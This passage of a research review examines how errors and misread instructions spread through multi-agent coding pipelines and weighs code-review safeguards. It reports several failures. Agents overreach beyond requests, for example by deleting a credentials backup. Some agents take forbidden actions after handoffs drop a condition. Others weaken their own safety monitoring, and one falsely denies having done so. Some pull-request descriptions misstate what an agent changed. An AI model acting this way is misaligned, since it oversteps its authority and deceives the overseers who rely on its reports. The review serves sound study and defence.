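All three gates used the same program and the same list of correct values, so their misses were correlated. If the program couldn't detect a false figure at gate 1, it usually couldn't at gate 2 either.

A repeated check can also catch mistakes that enter later in the chain, such as those the Analyst and the Writer would make in a real pipeline. This experiment couldn't measure that benefit because it planted every error before gate 1.

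*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) describes agents, built on much newer models, that write tools for analysing X-ray telescope data. Each new tool must pass automatic checks, which run its tests and scan the code for signs of invented data. A second model, from a different company, then reviews the tool.

To test these checks, Zhou planted 65 defects, such as a reversed sign or a test that could never fail. The automatic checks stopped 18, and the reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 46 of the other 47 (98%). In the financial chain, by contrast, the repeated gates caught 6% of what the first gate had missed.

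Two differences besides the kind of check help explain this. The reviewer saw the original brief for the tool, while the agents in the financial chain saw only the previous agent's text. Zhou also designed some defects to get past the automatic checks, which left more for the reviewer to find.

The reviewer was also very strict, rejecting 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect. If it had rejected changes at random at that rate, it would have stopped about 27 of the 47 defects. But it named the planted defect in its reasons in 44 of the 46 cases, so it was finding real faults. Most of its objections to changes with no planted defect also pointed to real weaknesses in the tests or code. Seven other models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects, and those that caught the most also tended to reject the most changes with no planted defect.

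Zhou checks what agents produce and doesn't rely on them to act on criticism. One reason is a study Zhou cites of 800 agent runs. In the most common failure, an agent found a flaw in its own work but reported the same conclusion anyway. The corrections the Analyst left out in the financial chain suggest a similar problem.

### When agents correct each other

Errors don't always survive this well. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on general topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. They tracked the models' own false or unsupported claims and planted no errors in these runs. Each model saw the original question and everything the earlier models had written.

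On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the average hallucination score in the three-model chains fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The researchers also matched claims between one answer and the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next model corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error stayed | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next model deleted it | 11.4% |
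| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| The next model spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| The meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Agents therefore repaired errors much more often than they amplified them. But some of the improvement came from agents saying less, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

Much of the fall in the score may also be due to which model went last. The averages for each model match the averages for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA may get lower scores than GPT-5.3 wherever it comes in the chain.

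A further test varied the order of the models. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 or 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 or 0.338. Even the higher scores are well below the 0.418 for a single model working alone, so the earlier answers seem to have helped.

A model may be able to use what it learned in training to correct a false claim about photosynthesis, but not an error about a company's private accounts or what an operator meant by a request. Software chains contain both kinds of error. The next agent can probably correct a coding agent's misuse of a popular library easily, but a mistaken instruction to "remove email logging" looks valid to any agent that never saw the original request.

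### Where the error enters

An error does much more damage if every agent receives it than if only one does. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of connecting agents, including a simple sequence, a vote, a debate and a mesh in which agents exchange messages. The study used three Qwen models and questions that required facts from several documents. It gave a factual error either to every agent, through their shared input, or to only one agent.

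Averaged over the six arrangements, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared input, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. With the smaller Qwen2.5 model, the mesh's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when the agents shared the error. Voting or debate can outweigh one misinformed agent, but it helps little when all the agents start from the same mistake. An issue is also a shared input, so adding more agents that read "remove email logging" would do little to protect the audit log.

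Yu and colleagues also built a model called REPA to predict how far errors spread. It compares runs with and without an error and estimates how strongly each agent's output responds to a change in its input. REPA then multiplies these estimates along each route through the system and adds the results.

In a simplified example, three agents in a row pass on 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 of the error they receive, so 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 of the original error reaches the end. If the first agent also sends its text straight to the third, that route adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The total is 1.08, so the error ends up slightly larger than it started even though each agent reduced it.

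REPA was good at ranking conditions by how strongly they responded to errors. Its predicted order had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured order, compared with 0.47 for a direct estimate that ignored the steps in between. It was much worse at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the direct estimate's 0.25 or 0.26. The language model that scored the changes also received information about the planted errors. It was instructed not to use this information as evidence, but the information may still have influenced the scores.

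### Does a coordinator help?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Two of their six task sets involved software, one fixing real bugs and the other working in a command-line terminal. They report that teams of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with a central coordinator by a factor of 4.4. They attribute the difference to the coordinator checking work before combining it.

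These figures count errors in the record of the agents' steps, so they don't mean that 17 times as many tasks failed. The independent agents worked separately, and the system combined their results only at the end, so their errors can't have grown by passing from agent to agent. More likely, several agents made more mistakes than one would, and nothing removed those mistakes before the end.

The comparison is still decent evidence that checking agents' work before combining it reduces errors. But it doesn't justify using a team for every task, because on planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

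### What is missing for software

The best software results with recent models cover only parts of the chain. Zhou's planted defects passed through checks on one agent's code, and the Python relay had no reviewer. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) plants small errors in agents' messages and follows them to the final result, but leaves software engineering to future work.

None of these studies plants a misreading in an issue and follows it through coding, review and merging. An experiment could do this by giving current agents a set of requests, distorting half of the resulting issues as in the audit-log example, and counting how many distortions reach the merged code. It would also need to record which step caught each of the other distortions.

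## How do instructions change on the way to becoming actions?

An agent can carry out an instruction perfectly and still do something nobody asked for. "Remove email logging" is a workable instruction, but it means something different from what the operator wrote, and the only way to find this out is to compare it with what the operator wanted. By contrast, anyone with a company's filings can show that a false cost figure in its financial report is wrong.

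### Four changes at a handoff

The operator's request about customers' email addresses could have changed in at least four ways. Two of the rows below use a slightly altered version of the request to show how.

| Change | What the operator wrote | What came out of the handoff |
|---|---|---|
| A condition drops out | "Stop logging customers' email addresses, but keep the audit log" | An issue that reads "stop logging customers' email addresses" |
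| The scope widens | "Stop logging customers' email addresses" | An issue that reads "remove email logging" |
| A new requirement appears | "Stop logging customers' email addresses" | An issue that also demands the deletion of all logs after 30 days |
| The agent assumes permission | "Why are customers' email addresses in our logs?" | A pull request that changes the logging code |

In the running example, the scope widened twice. The triage agent shortened the request, and the coding agent took "email logging" to mean the whole logging module. Either step might have been harmless without the other. A coding agent that read the short issue narrowly would have removed only the addresses, and one that saw the operator's full sentence would have had little reason to delete the module.

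### How a condition stops counting

A condition can lose its force even if it stays in the text. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that can't go to a vendor until the security team approves it. A reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing. The message to the next agent still mentions this, but as a formality that shouldn't get in the way of the deadline. The next agent acknowledges the missing approval and asks to send the document anyway.

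The study covered 1,296 cases with invented business tasks. In every case, the reviewing agent had correctly identified the requirement, and the last agent saw the message but not the full policy behind it.

| Type of handoff | Requirement weakened or lost | Last agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement copied in full | 0% | 0% |
| Summary in a format that kept the key fields | 27.8% | 0% |
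| Summary of a summary, over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Requirement folded into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |

The researchers chose handoffs that seemed likely to weaken a requirement, so these rates don't show how often ordinary handoffs lose one. They also told the last agent to trust the message and not to let mere caveats stop it, so their instructions partly caused the forbidden actions.

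In the repair test, the researchers took 64 handoff messages, most of them damaged, and ran each one twice. Without any repair, the last agent chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. This fell to zero when they restored the full requirement, including who could approve the action and what to do in the meantime. Prompting the agent to check for authorisation reduced the rate to 1.6% but left the messages unchanged. An agent can therefore act safely on a damaged message, but the next agent to rely on that message may not check for authorisation.

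A condition can also disappear when only one agent is involved. During long jobs, agent software often saves space by replacing the earlier conversation, including the agent's instructions, with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries that kept the task but left out the prohibitions. In simulated workplaces where a forbidden action was available, agents working from these summaries took it in 87% of runs. When the summary kept the prohibitions, they never did. Time pressure had little effect by itself.

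The 87% figure suggests that agents rarely work out a missing rule for themselves. It isn't evidence that they disobeyed, because they couldn't see the rule.

Both studies weakened or removed the conditions on purpose. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often details go missing when no one removes them on purpose. In it, models built AI agents for simulated business customers. In the study's own test setup, one agent interviewed the customer and wrote instructions for a coding agent, which saw nothing else. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the data fields the product needed were lost along the way. The strongest models didn't have this problem, so it may fade as models improve.

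Some requirements never reached the instructions, because the simulated customer gave details only when asked. Even Claude Opus 5 drew out only 65% of them. If a coding agent needs a detail that was dropped at one handoff, it has to make one up, and that invention can become a requirement at the next handoff.

### Doing more than the request

Agents are more likely to overreach when nobody writes down the limits of a task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks that left room to overreach. One was to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were clearly rubbish. A third file was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of a live system's credentials. Three of the four agent products deleted the backup.

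On matched tasks, Claude Code never went beyond the request when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but it did in 17.1% of runs when only that statement was removed. This is a problem for handoffs because a summary can easily leave out a limit and still describe the task correctly.

The software around the model mattered even more. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overreached in 5.4% to 27.7%. These results favour agents that ask, though in a pipeline the answer may come from another agent that doesn't know the limits either.

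*SNARE* (2026) reports a similar overall rate, with agents taking unauthorised extra actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs across 20 pairings of agent software and model. Both studies used tasks designed to bring out this behaviour, so neither shows how often it happens in everyday work.

Tests based on real coding sessions found less overreach on average. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 sessions from public projects, cut each one off partway and had an AI model play the user from there. Across all their tests, the average overreach score was between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, depending on the model.

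In one of the tests, the user asked only questions, such as why some code was slow, and never requested a change. GPT-5.6 Terra changed files anyway in 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. In one session, the user asked whether an idea was feasible, and DeepSeek built it. In another, the user questioned one of Kimi's design choices, and Kimi edited three files and added a change the user had never mentioned.

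These counts probably overstate the number of changes to how a program works. A person checked ten of the AI judge's verdicts and disagreed with three, all about edits to comments or documents. Many users may also have wanted the fix. A developer who asks a question and gets code can see what happened and undo it. But in a pipeline, the question might come from a review agent, and the person who approves the result may never learn that it began as a question.

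### OpenAI's monitoring cases

Agents have also assumed permission in real work. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One later falsely told its user that it hadn't done so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

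Two cases are too few to show how common this is. But the agents probably didn't just forget the safeguards, because they had considered them before acting. The false denial is a separate problem, since people often rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

### When the description doesn't match the change

The account that matters most in code review is the pull request's description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with changes in 23,247 agent requests from the AIDev dataset. They gave each request a score from 0 to 1:

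score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change. The file part measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, changed. The task part measures whether the description's wording fits the type of work. The researchers treated a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406 such mismatches (1.7%).

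The true rate is probably a little higher than 1.7%. In a sample of 600 requests that people had labelled, 74% of the requests the score flagged were real mismatches, but it found only 55% of the mismatches in the sample. Correcting for both gives about 2.3% (1.7% × 0.74 ÷ 0.55), although the sample wasn't random.

The researchers also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand into eight types. In 45.4% of them, the description included changes the agent hadn't made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8%, it had placeholder or incomplete text.

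Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others. Among merged requests, those with a serious mismatch took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, while the others took 16.0 hours. Gong and colleagues suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine reviewers' trust.

Much of the gap in acceptance comes from one agent, Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests. Projects merged only eight of those 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for mismatched requests and 82% for the others, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20. Copilot can open a draft before it has done the work, so some of its descriptions may be plans that it never carried out. A maintainer can reject an empty pull request without noticing anything wrong with its description. The link between mismatches and lower acceptance persisted after the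 researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, so Copilot probably isn't the whole explanation.

A reviewer can catch an exaggerated description fairly easily, by looking for the promised change and not finding it, but has nothing to look for when a description leaves something out. Incomplete descriptions may be a bigger problem than the 1.7% suggests, because many of the merged performance changes that Qi and colleagues reran had undisclosed effects.

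### Why the reviewer inherits the mistake

The change that deleted the audit log could easily have passed this kind of check. The coding agent thought its task was to remove the email logging module, so it would have described the change that way, and the diff would have shown the same thing. Because an agent writes the description and the code from the same understanding of the task, the two can match even when that understanding is wrong.

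Reviewers depend on descriptions partly because they have little other information. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, explain that reviewers judge a change by what they can see, such as its description, its tests and the contributor's replies, and rarely know how the author produced each line. A reviewer who starts with the description learns the purpose of the change from the same agent that may have misunderstood it, and then finds that the code fits that purpose.

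Reading the diff first would help with an incomplete description, because the diff shows the deleted files. It would help less with a misread request, because the reviewer would still have to learn the purpose of the change from another source.

### Can other agents correct a misreading?

As with other shared errors, adding agents doesn't reliably correct a misreading. In an early study of how multi-agent systems fail, Cemri and colleagues analysed seven systems on more than 200 tasks with help from six experts. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: problems with the specification, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of the result. All three groups are represented in the audit-log case, where the issue was vague, the coding agent pursued a different goal from the operator's, and the review agent relied on the tests. Because the taxonomy dates from 2025, it is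 more useful as a list of things to look for than as a guide to how often current systems fail.

A more recent taxonomy gives a better idea of which failures matter. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which several agents answered a question, saw one another's answers and tried again. They built the taxonomy from 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer, then compared failed debates with 500 successful ones.

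| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Agreement reached too early | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong framing of the problem that persisted | 8% | 60% |

Successful and unsuccessful agents made reasoning errors equally often, but the successful ones were better at abandoning a wrong approach. This is partly true by definition, because a debate that dropped its wrong framing would have been less likely to end with a wrong answer.

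The comparison of team designs avoids that problem. Teams of seven agents didn't fail significantly less often than teams of three. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. The study tested debates rather than software pipelines, and it used open-weight models, some of them small. Still, the result suggests that the operator's original sentence would have helped the agents in the audit-log case more than another agent's opinion of the issue.

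### Who can notice each change?

A reviewer who sees only the last handoff can check whether the code matches the description and the issue. To check whether the code does what the requester intended, the reviewer needs the original request or someone who knows its purpose.

| Change | What gives it away | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | It is in the request but not in the issue | Someone who compares the two |
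| Widened scope | The change affects things that the request didn't mention | The requester, or a reviewer who knows what else the code does |
| Invented requirement | Nobody can say who asked for it | A reviewer who tries to find its source |
| Assumed permission | Nobody with authority allowed the action | The person responsible for whatever the agent changed |

A reviewer can question extra work, such as a deleted module, but a dropped condition may leave no sign in the code. If the operator had also asked for a copy of the old logs before the change and the triage agent had left this out, nothing in the diff would have suggested that a copy was missing.

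This puts a limit on what careful reading can achieve. Suppose 60% of an agent's faulty changes come from misread requests and 40% from bad code. A reviewer who sees only the issue catches 80% of the bad code but none of the misreadings, so the escape probability is:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

A reviewer who caught every coding fault would still let 60% of the faulty changes through. If seeing the original request helped the first reviewer catch half of the misreadings, the escape probability would fall to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, even if they read code no better than before.

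The person who made the request knows best what they meant by it, but may check only for the result they wanted. The operator's request didn't mention the audit log, so once the email addresses were gone, the operator would have no particular reason to check the log.

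## Which safeguards stop errors, and what do they cost?

Software teams have adopted far more safeguards than anyone has tested. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reviewed 50 company posts, project policies, essays and news reports published between October 2025 and October 2026. None of the 50 sources tested whether a proposed remedy improves review.

The documents described five problems. The most common, in 35 of them, was that reviewers can't keep up. In 22, it was that nobody keeps the prompts and decisions behind agents' code. Two problems appeared in 21 documents each: projects and contributors no longer share expectations about contributions, and people are confused about who is responsible for a change. The volume of changes and the load on hosting systems came up in 15. These counts partly reflect who wrote the documents. Vendors published 22 of them,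 and the loss of prompts came up in every document from two companies whose products store agents' sessions. All nine documents from project maintainers discussed expectations about contributions, and none mentioned the volume of changes.

The evidence for each safeguard varies a lot:

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Review ranked by risk | Too little time for dangerous changes | In use, effect untested |
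| Records of the original request | Instructions that change at handoffs | Tested on agents, not on human reviewers |
| Reviewer from another model family | Blind spots that author and reviewer share | Tested, with moderate gains |
| Rotation of human reviewers | Habituation | Proposed only |
| Audits of approval streaks | Rubber-stamping | Proposed only |
| Planted defects | Unknown escape probability | Tested on AI reviewers and permission prompts, not as a routine check on human code review |
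| Submission limits | More changes than people can review | In use, effect on faults untested |
| Staged release and quick reversal | Faults that every reviewer missed | In use, no controlled test |

### Review ranked by risk

Risk-ranked review gives the most human attention to the changes that could do the most damage. It appeared in 14 of the 50 documents.

Reviewers already seem to want more explanation when a change is riskier or written by AI. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners on whether they would accept a change that had passed CI without asking for more explanation. For a low-risk cleanup, 73.6% were likely to accept an AI-written change and 86.2% a human-written one. The figures were 19.7% and 52.3% for a reorganisation of code that claimed to leave its behaviour alone, and 5.4% and 8.4% for a change to security code. The wording and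 order of the questions may have exaggerated the gaps between AI-written and human-written changes, but it makes sense that the widest gap is for reorganised code, where passing tests are weak evidence that the behaviour stayed the same.

Two members of the Claude Code team describe Anthropic's rule for code review in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Important parts of the product have a code owner, a person responsible for their quality who must approve every change to them. Code owners review all critical changes to the core by hand, while AI review alone covers a growing share of the outer layers. Over more than six months, the team moved from human review of everything to dropping it for particular files once the AI reviewer seemed to catch every issue in them.

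This approach is sensible, but "every issue" can only include those somebody found. A fault that both the person and the AI missed would count against neither until it caused trouble. The rule also takes up the code owners' time, and a change has to wait if its owner is away.

### Ten hours for a hundred requests

An invented example shows how much ranking could help. A reviewer has ten hours for 100 pull requests, of which ten are risky and 90 are routine. Each has a 10% chance of containing a fault. A fault that escapes costs 100 hours of repair work in a risky request and one hour in a routine one. Every six minutes of reading halves the chance that a fault escapes. For each group:

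expected harm = requests × 0.1 × escape probability × hours of repair per fault

If the reviewer spends six minutes on every request, half the faults escape:

10 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 + 90 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 54.5 hours

If the reviewer spends 24 minutes on each risky request and four minutes on each routine one, the total is still ten hours. The escape probability falls to 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06 for risky requests and rises to about 0.63 for routine ones:

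10 × 0.1 × 0.0625 × 100 + 90 × 0.1 × 0.63 × 1 ≈ 11.9 hours

If the reviewer spent an hour on each risky request and didn't open the others, the expected harm would fall to 9.1 hours.

But all this assumes that the reviewer knows which requests are risky. Suppose a program always labels ten requests as risky, and some of its choices are wrong. The table gives the expected harm in hours:

| Risky requests that the label finds | Equal time for all | 24 minutes if labelled risky, 4 if not | An hour if labelled risky, none if not |
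|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 54.5 | 11.9 | 9.1 |
| 9 of 10 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 19.0 |
| 7 of 10 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 38.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 58.5 |
| 1 of 10 (chance) | 54.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 |

A mediocre risk label is still useful if every request gets at least a few minutes of review. Giving labelled requests extra time works better than giving all requests equal time as long as the label marks at least about a quarter of the risky ones. Skipping unlabelled requests is better than reviewing them briefly only when the label is nearly perfect, and a single missed risky request is enough to make skipping worse.

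The label also depends on what the labelling program checks. A program that reads the title "remove email logging" will probably label the request as routine, while one that checks which files are deleted might notice that the audit log is among them. A misread instruction can make a change both wrong and harmless-looking, so mislabelled requests may be more likely to be faulty than the rest. The table is based on the assumption that they aren't, so it may be too optimistic.

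### Records that keep the original request

A provenance record lets a reviewer compare the finished change with the original request. These records differ in how much they keep. The Linux kernel and LLVM, a large compiler project, ask contributors to add a line naming the AI tool they used. Entire, a company that sells this kind of record-keeping, saves the agent's prompts, conversation and tool use alongside each code change. In the audit-log case, naming the tool would not have helped, but keeping the operator's own sentence would have, particularly if somebody had compared it with the issue before other agents built on the mistake.

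Six documents in the review proposed that people review the instructions given to the agent, and four of them proposed doing this instead of reviewing the code. That looks risky, because a reviewer would probably have approved the instruction "remove email logging".

The best evidence for these records comes from tests by Sun and colleagues, in which agents stopped choosing the forbidden action once the handoff message included the full requirement again. It is unknown whether the records help people. None of the 22 documents that complained about lost prompts tested whether session records help reviewers find defects. Treude and Baltes plan to have developers review agents' changes with either the diff alone or the diff plus the prompt, a short explanation or the full session record. They plan to measure defects found, false alarms and time.

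The main drawback is probably the time reviewing takes. If a full session takes 15 minutes to read, 100 take 25 hours. Reading the original request might take ten seconds, or about 17 minutes for all 100. It would make sense to put the original request at the top of every pull request and save the session for when something looks odd. Sessions may also contain passwords or customer data, so somebody has to control who can read them.

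Rahman and colleagues propose a broader record called a stewardship trace. It would list what the agent generated, what a person revised, which checks the person ran, which assumptions remain open and who will maintain the code. These are the right things to record, but an agent could fill in most of them too, so the trace's reliability depends on the person who vouches for it.

### A reviewer from another model family

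A reviewer from a different model family catches some errors that a reviewer from the author's own family misses, though both still miss many of the same ones. Adding a second reviewer also adds fees and false alarms. At the price Anthropic quotes for its own tool, a second review of 1,000 changes would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

A reviewer can also use disagreements between two models to decide what to check. Treude and Baltes had a Claude model and a GPT model classify their documents separately, and the two agreed on 88% of 819 decisions. One of the researchers settled the 99 disagreements. The same researcher checked a random 15% of the 550 decisions on which both models and an earlier AI-assisted attempt agreed, and changed only one. Treude and Baltes still warn that both models could make the same mistakes. The random sample is essential because a person who reads only the disagreements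 will never find those mistakes.

### Rotation and streak audits

Yu and colleagues propose three untested remedies for habituation. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of agents' requests, inspect long runs of approvals a second time, and show reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later.

The permission-prompt experiment gives a very rough idea of what rotation might achieve. If rotation kept reviewers as alert as the testers were early in a session, about five out of six dangerous commands would still get through. Pull requests may be different, but rotation can't fix carelessness that reviewers start with.

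Rotation also sends code to reviewers who know it less well. A reviewer new to the accounts library would have been unlikely to know that nothing else recorded who opened an account.

Streak audits run into a statistical problem as agents improve. A long streak is suspicious only if a careful reviewer would have found something to reject. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of faults and rejects nothing else. The chance of 50 approvals in a row is:

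- 10% of changes faulty: (1 − 0.08)⁵⁰ ≈ 1.5%
- 2% of changes faulty: (1 − 0.016)⁵⁰ ≈ 45%

With the better agent, almost half of all careful reviewers would trigger the alarm. The second inspection would also reveal little about the reviewer. Ten changes from that agent have only an 18% chance of containing at least one fault (1 − 0.98¹⁰), so an auditor who re-read ten would usually find nothing, whether or not the reviewer had been paying attention.

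### Planted defects

A team can avoid this problem by planting known defects in the changes it sends for review and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Zhou's comparison of eight models showed that the method works well on AI reviewers. The Claude Code team does something similar with old mistakes. It explained in Willison's interview that it updates its AI reviewer to catch the pull requests that caused incidents and keeps them as permanent tests. A new model must do well on these tests before it replaces the old one. The tests should stop the same mistake from getting through twice, but they cover only faults that somebody noticed.

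Testing a reviewer this way takes many planted faults. If a reviewer misses four out of 20, the estimated escape probability is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. With 20 misses out of 100, the interval narrows to 13% to 29%. Most teams could therefore measure the whole group long before they could judge one person, and measuring the group is probably healthier.

Planting faults might also improve attention, because people miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. If 2% of an agent's changes are faulty, a team would have to add about nine faulty changes for every 100 real ones to raise the faulty share to 10%. A reviewer with ten hours would spend about 50 minutes on the planted changes. At an escape probability of 20%, reviewers would approve about two of the nine, so a program must remove them before the merge. This approach hasn't been tested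 on code reviewers, who might just learn to recognise the kind of fault their employer plants.

### Limits on submissions

A team can also limit how many changes reach its reviewers. Treude and Baltes found that projects had adopted this kind of restriction more often than any other response. GitHub now lets maintainers cap the number of open pull requests from people without permission to change the codebase, or turn pull requests off altogether. Ladybird, a web browser project, accepts code only from its maintainers. Godot (2026), which makes software for building games, calls review its largest bottleneck. It decided that people with three or fewer merged pull requests would need permission to propose new features.

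Ghostty, an open-source terminal program, tightened its rules in steps. It first required contributors to disclose any AI help, and within weeks about half of its pull requests did so, according to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*. In January 2026, Ghostty began allowing AI-written contributions only from maintainers or for issues they had already accepted, and threatened to ban anyone who submitted bad AI work. The project reported at the time that bad requests had risen about tenfold, according to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*. Since February 2026, first-time contributors have had to describe their plan in their own words, and Ghostty automatically closes their pull requests unless a maintainer has vouched for them.

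These limits save reviewers' time almost by definition, but no one has measured whether fewer faults get merged. They also turn away good work. Treude and Baltes point out that newcomers lose a way to learn the code and earn maintainers' trust. Rules aimed at outsiders do little inside a company, where agents usually have permission to submit as much as they like. A company would need its own cap, based on how much its reviewers can read, and would have to accept that some work waits.

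Another option is to limit what counts as ready for review. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 64.9% of practitioners put off AI-written requests with vague descriptions. About half put off very large requests, and about half put off requests that change behaviour without tests. The researchers call the missing explanation and checking "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to do the work that the submitter left out. When asked for new team rules, a third of the 171 respondents who gave a usable answer wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as a trial run for a database change. Only 17.5% wanted limits on volume.

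Rules that require evidence seem fairer than rules about AI use, since a careful contributor can provide the evidence. But agents can easily write clear descriptions and plenty of tests, so evidence requirements may filter out fewer and fewer contributions.

### Staged release and quick reversal

Staged release sends a change to a few users or services before the rest, and a rollback restores the old version if something breaks. Both limit the damage from faults that got past every reviewer.

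Spotify particularly needs safeguards because it runs nearly 3,000 services, and its system for changing many of them at once merges most changes automatically after checks. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the number of changes merged each month has more than doubled with AI. *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, a September 2026 post by Singer, the company's head of technology, describes how Spotify responded when an automated upgrade failed after passing its checks. Spotify added capacity for rollbacks and now runs automated changes during the working hours of the team that owns the service, presumably so that the team can react quickly. This rule slows changes significantly, since a 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the hours in a week.

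Spotify was still making these changes when Singer wrote, so they are better evidence of what an experienced company considers worthwhile than of how well they work. Singer also warns that each release can look fine while small problems build up over many releases.

Spotify has described a slower process for its phone app. Each weekly version gets its own copy of the code, which then accepts only critical fixes while volunteers try a public test version and teams test their own features by hand. Less urgent fixes and new features have to wait for a later version.

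As with waiting periods for library updates, somebody has to notice the problem before everyone has the change. Anthropic ships only those Claude Code features that enough of its own employees keep using. That is a good test of whether a feature is useful, but it wouldn't catch a missing audit log, because people wouldn't stop using the product over it. A rollback can't undo all the damage either. If the company in the running example noticed the missing log after six weeks, it could restore the module within the hour, but six weeks of records would be permanently lost.

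### Who answers for a change that nobody understood?

Some open-source projects try to keep all such changes out. Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* requires contributors to understand all of their code and be able to explain, without AI help, how it interacts with the rest of the system. The Rust programming language project accepts AI-written changes only if they are noncritical, are arranged in advance, and meet other conditions. LLVM bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval.

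Before reviewing an AI-written request, 41.8% of the respondents to Rahman and colleagues looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 32.2% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. But a person can easily write such a statement without reading the change. An explanation of the change in the person's own words is much harder to fake, but it takes longer. At five minutes each, explaining the 30,000 changes that Anthropic merged on its busiest days would take 2,500 hours a day.

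Blame can be complicated even when a person acted. Amazon's shopping site had a string of outages in March 2026. According to Amazon, only one involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The engineer, the people who wrote the wiki and the people who built those systems all contributed to the outage.

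It isn't clear how Amazon changed its rules. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies this, so the reported rule shouldn't count as an example of the safeguard. However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document obtained by CNBC included a promise of "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

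A senior engineer's signature would have the same weakness as any other approval if the engineer didn't understand the change. It seems fairer to hold people responsible for what they could see and control. An approver can answer for the diff they approved, and a code owner for the state of their part of the system. If a company lets a class of changes merge unread, whoever made that decision should answer for the results.

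In the audit-log case, the approver should have read the list of deleted files. But whoever set up the triage agent also let it replace the operator's wording with its own, and nobody later in the chain could have restored the original sentence.
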